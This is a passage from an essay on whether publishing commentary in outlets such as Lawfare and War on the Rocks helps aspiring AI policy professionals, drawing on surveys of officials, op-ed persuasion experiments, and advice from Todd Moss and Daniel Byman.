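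Vance's case is a poor guide for junior applicants, because he had years to win Trump over, while a hiring manager who dislikes an applicant's old article can interview someone else. The applicant would never find out why, so it is hard to know how often this happens. An edited article is probably still safer than a social media account, because it has room for qualifications and an editor may catch the worst lines. But it still takes a position, and a member of Congress who opposes licensing AI models may not want an aide who has publicly argued for it, even politely.

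Parsons, who takes the risk of online harassment seriously, suggests people can write under a pseudonym and reveal it selectively. N.S. Lyons, another newsletter writer on ChinaTalk's list, started anonymously and later got a job in the administration. A pseudonym suits a newsletter better than an article in Lawfare or War on the Rocks, where much of the point is to publish under one's real name.

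## Do these articles reach and influence policymakers?

Officials probably read some of these articles, and experiments with newspaper op-eds suggest that such articles can change minds. There is much less evidence that they change what the government does. Career advice tends not to distinguish between these claims, but an official who reads an article may disagree with it, or may agree but have no power to act.

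### What officials read

Researchers have surveyed American officials about their sources at least three times. For the first survey, *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to contact 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H.W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 of them (about 25%) completed it. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP, 2018) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, ran the second. It received answers from 625 people who had worked on security, trade or development in the executive branch under Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. TRIP's summary gives no response rate.

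Both surveys asked how important various sources were to the officials' work. The table shows the share who answered "very important".

| Source | 2011 survey | 2017–18 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 66% | 70% |
| Newspapers (with magazines in 2017–18) | 64% | 63% |
| Think tank reports | not asked | 42% |
| Professional or policy journals | 24% | 36% |
| Blogs (with news sites and streaming in 2011) | 22% | 11% |
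| Television and radio | 10% | 13% |

Neither survey asked about Lawfare or War on the Rocks by name, and War on the Rocks didn't exist in 2011. Both are also hard to categorize. An official might consider Lawfare a blog or a policy journal, and while 90% of the second group called policy journals at least somewhat important, only 54% said the same of blogs.

A more relevant TRIP question was how often officials had visited blogs or new media written by international relations scholars, a category that includes a fair amount of what both outlets publish. About a third of those who answered had done so at least a few times a week, and 19% never had.

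The third survey, *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), went to 3,579 people who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Only 291 (about 8%) responded. They could pick up to three main sources of information about international affairs. Internet news came first, with 48%, and 36% chose their work or professional network. Only 7% chose podcasts, which both outlets also produce. The list of options didn't include blogs, policy journals or think tank reports, so we can learn little from it about commentary articles.

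People who answer a professor's survey are probably more interested in outside analysis than people who don't respond. The respondents were also fairly senior and old, with an average age of 59 in the first survey and a typical age in the early sixties in the second. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that Avey and Desch heard mostly from the Defense Department, although junior officials across the government often use scholarship. None of the three surveys covered congressional staff, though a 28-year-old legislative aide may be the most likely reader of an article on AI regulation.

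The outlets make larger claims about their own readers. War on the Rocks, for instance, sells subscriptions as access to "content trusted by policymakers". That pitch appears above articles such as *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which is about the American military's use of AI. The claim could well be true, but it is advertising, and it doesn't show how many policymakers open any one article.

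### Whether articles change minds

The best evidence on persuasion comes from two randomised experiments in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers showed each participant one real op-ed or none, then asked everyone the same questions about policy. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on the Amtrak railway, climate change, a flat income tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote most of the op-eds. Cato also paid the participants' fees, but agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

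The first experiment recruited 3,571 members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the second, the researchers emailed 32,498 people they considered political or policy professionals, including journalists, think tank scholars, law professors, lobbyists, financiers and congressional staff. About 7%, or 2,181 people, took part without pay. This group didn't see the climate op-ed.

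The op-eds moved both groups towards the author's view. The average effect was 0.52 standard deviations among the public and 0.28 among the professionals, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. The op-eds increased the share of people who agreed with the author by an estimated 13 to 21 percentage points among the public and 6 to 12 among the professionals, depending on where the researchers drew the line between agreeing and disagreeing.

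Among the professionals, the Amtrak and Wall Street op-eds had clear effects on both of the study's main measures, a single question and a scale combining several. The flat tax op-ed had a clear effect only on the single question, and the veterans op-ed only on the scale.

About half of the initial effect remained after ten days. Coppock and colleagues surveyed the public sample again after 30 days and found that the effect had barely faded further. They didn't survey the professionals again after the tenth day, so the finding that the effect lasts at least a month applies only to the public.

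Articles in Lawfare or War on the Rocks probably have smaller effects than these experiments found. Participants received an article to read, whereas a busy official can skip it, so the researchers say their estimates may be an upper bound. The professionals in the experiment changed their views only about half as much as the public did, and people who work on AI policy every day might change theirs even less because they know more about the subject. But AI keeps raising questions on which few officials have a settled view, and an article may have more effect on those than on a familiar argument about taxes. The experiments tested op-eds, which Lawfare rarely publishes, and didn't test even-handed analysis.

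A specialist article also has far fewer readers than an op-ed in a major publication, which Coppock and colleagues estimate reaches about 400,000 people. Even if one in ten of those people changed their mind, national opinion would shift by only about 0.02 percentage points. The case for a specialist outlet therefore depends on who its readers are. If 200 people who work on an issue read an article and it persuaded 6% to 12% of them, it would persuade 12 to 24 people. That could matter a great deal if one of them was drafting the relevant rule.

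Coppock and colleagues mention that op-eds might bring their authors name recognition in policy circles, but their experiments measured only opinions about policy. Readers could have agreed with an op-ed and forgotten who wrote it, and publishing to build credibility works only if they remember the author.

In its second survey, TRIP ran a different experiment, asking officials to imagine that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States. Respectively, 27%, 56% and 77% of officials said this would make them more likely to support the policy. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and four colleagues, 2022) concludes from this survey that scholarly findings can shift officials' views. But the officials were predicting their own reactions to an unnamed policy, and one article by an unknown author doesn't show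 anything close to a 93% consensus. A newcomer might do better to show that experts who usually disagree support the same proposal.

### Whether articles change policy

It is hard to document a case in which a recent AI article from either outlet changed a law or official policy. However, Cogs of War published Sebastian Elbaum's *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* in June 2026, and a report based on a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners cited it three months later. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) uses the article to support a passage on how Chinese AI models are catching up with American ones.

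The report came from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, so its citation of Elbaum's article is evidence that the article reached people who try to influence the government, but not that the government acted on it. The report uses the article for background facts and doesn't take up a proposal from it. Hearing records, bills and agency documents may cite other AI articles, but those citations would also be weak evidence of influence, because staff can add them to support a decision they have already made.

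Officials can also use an idea without crediting anyone. The Trump administration came to favour the pre-emption that Ball and Rozenshtein had argued for in Lawfare, but Ball worked in the White House for part of that time, so an outsider can't separate the article's effect from that of his work there.

### Public articles and private memos

Todd Moss of the Energy for Growth Hub, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, doubts that publishing achieves much by itself. In his interview with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, he complains that many people treat an op-ed as an end in itself, hoping to impress their family, when it should be a means of influencing policy.

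He suggests that candidates interviewing at a think tank ask the interviewer what a recent op-ed was for. A good answer might be that a senator's staff called about it and then changed a bill, though the interviewer might also honestly say that nothing happened.

Most of Moss's policy work consists of short, private memos. He writes each one to get its reader to take a particular action, and says that working in public would undermine this. He wants officials to feel that the policy is theirs, and an outsider who talks too openly can lose a contact for good. Short memos also suit officials. When Moss worked at the State Department, he never saw a regression table, but he received a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less.

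Working privately also lets authors revise an idea before they have defended it in public. Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, took their plan for what became the US Development Finance Corporation to Senator Bob Corker, who told them in the first meeting that it was terrible. They answered his objections, and by the third conversation his aide was suggesting improvements. If they had started with an article, Corker might have attacked the plan publicly and found it harder to change his mind.

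However, this story is about a well-connected policy expert who could get a meeting with the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A newcomer to AI policy can write an excellent memo and have nobody to send it to. Moss partly addresses this problem when he says his organisation puts out "a good amount of public content" because it helps build its network. An article can give its author a reason to contact an official, and give the official a quick way to check whether the author is worth meeting.

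Public writing is only one way to build that network, and Moss seems more enthusiastic about lunches and happy hours. Some of his most useful contacts are people he met when they were congressional interns and kept in touch with for ten years. His account of private influence is difficult to check because the memos are secret and he judges their success himself. He admits that most attempts to influence the government from outside fail.

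### What makes an article usable

Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who edits Lawfare's Foreign Policy Essay series, sets a modest goal for outside writers. An article won't make the government reverse course, Byman (2016), in *Five Tips for Policy Relevance*, writes, but its ideas can become part of the discussion while officials are making policy. He advises authors to:

- concentrate on things that officials can control
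- write before senior officials have made a decision
- prepare for unexpected events, when nobody has a settled position yet
- look for policies that are failing by the government's own standards
- understand which offices will support or oppose the idea

In *Writing Policy Recommendations for Academic Journals* (2024), Byman advises authors to start from a problem that officials are dealing with, or should be, work out who could act on the article, and acknowledge their proposal's drawbacks. Officials usually choose between several bad options, so showing that the current policy is flawed doesn't help much unless the alternative is better. He also recommends turning long academic work into short articles, which busy senior officials are more likely to read.

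The Pentagon's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, shows how this might work for AI. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. An author could have proposed that the Pentagon retest a targeting system whenever a contractor replaces the AI model inside it. The drafters could have written that into the directive because the Pentagon sets its own testing requirements, whereas an article warning that autonomous weapons are dangerous would have given them nothing to add.

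The author would need to publish early, while the drafters can still add a paragraph. That is difficult when an outlet's review takes several weeks, and harder for someone who also needs prepublication review. The author should specify which office would run the tests and how long they would take. Officials responsible for testing might welcome an outside argument for more of it, while those trying to field systems quickly would probably object.

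An article proposing tests for AI systems would need to address the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which holds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who accepts that view will reject any proposal that seems to add months. The author could suggest a deadline for each test, or exempt small updates, and explain which failures the reduced testing would miss.

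Byman's advice comes from experience, and he doesn't test whether articles that follow it have more influence. His main example of outside analysis influencing policy is the Bush administration's decision to send more troops to Iraq when the existing policy was plainly failing, and he doesn't credit any single article with that decision. He also warns that writing early means wasting a lot of time on proposals that would have failed anyway. Whoever wrote the testing article could reduce that waste by cutting the article to one page and sending it to the person drafting the relevant section, if they can find out who that is.
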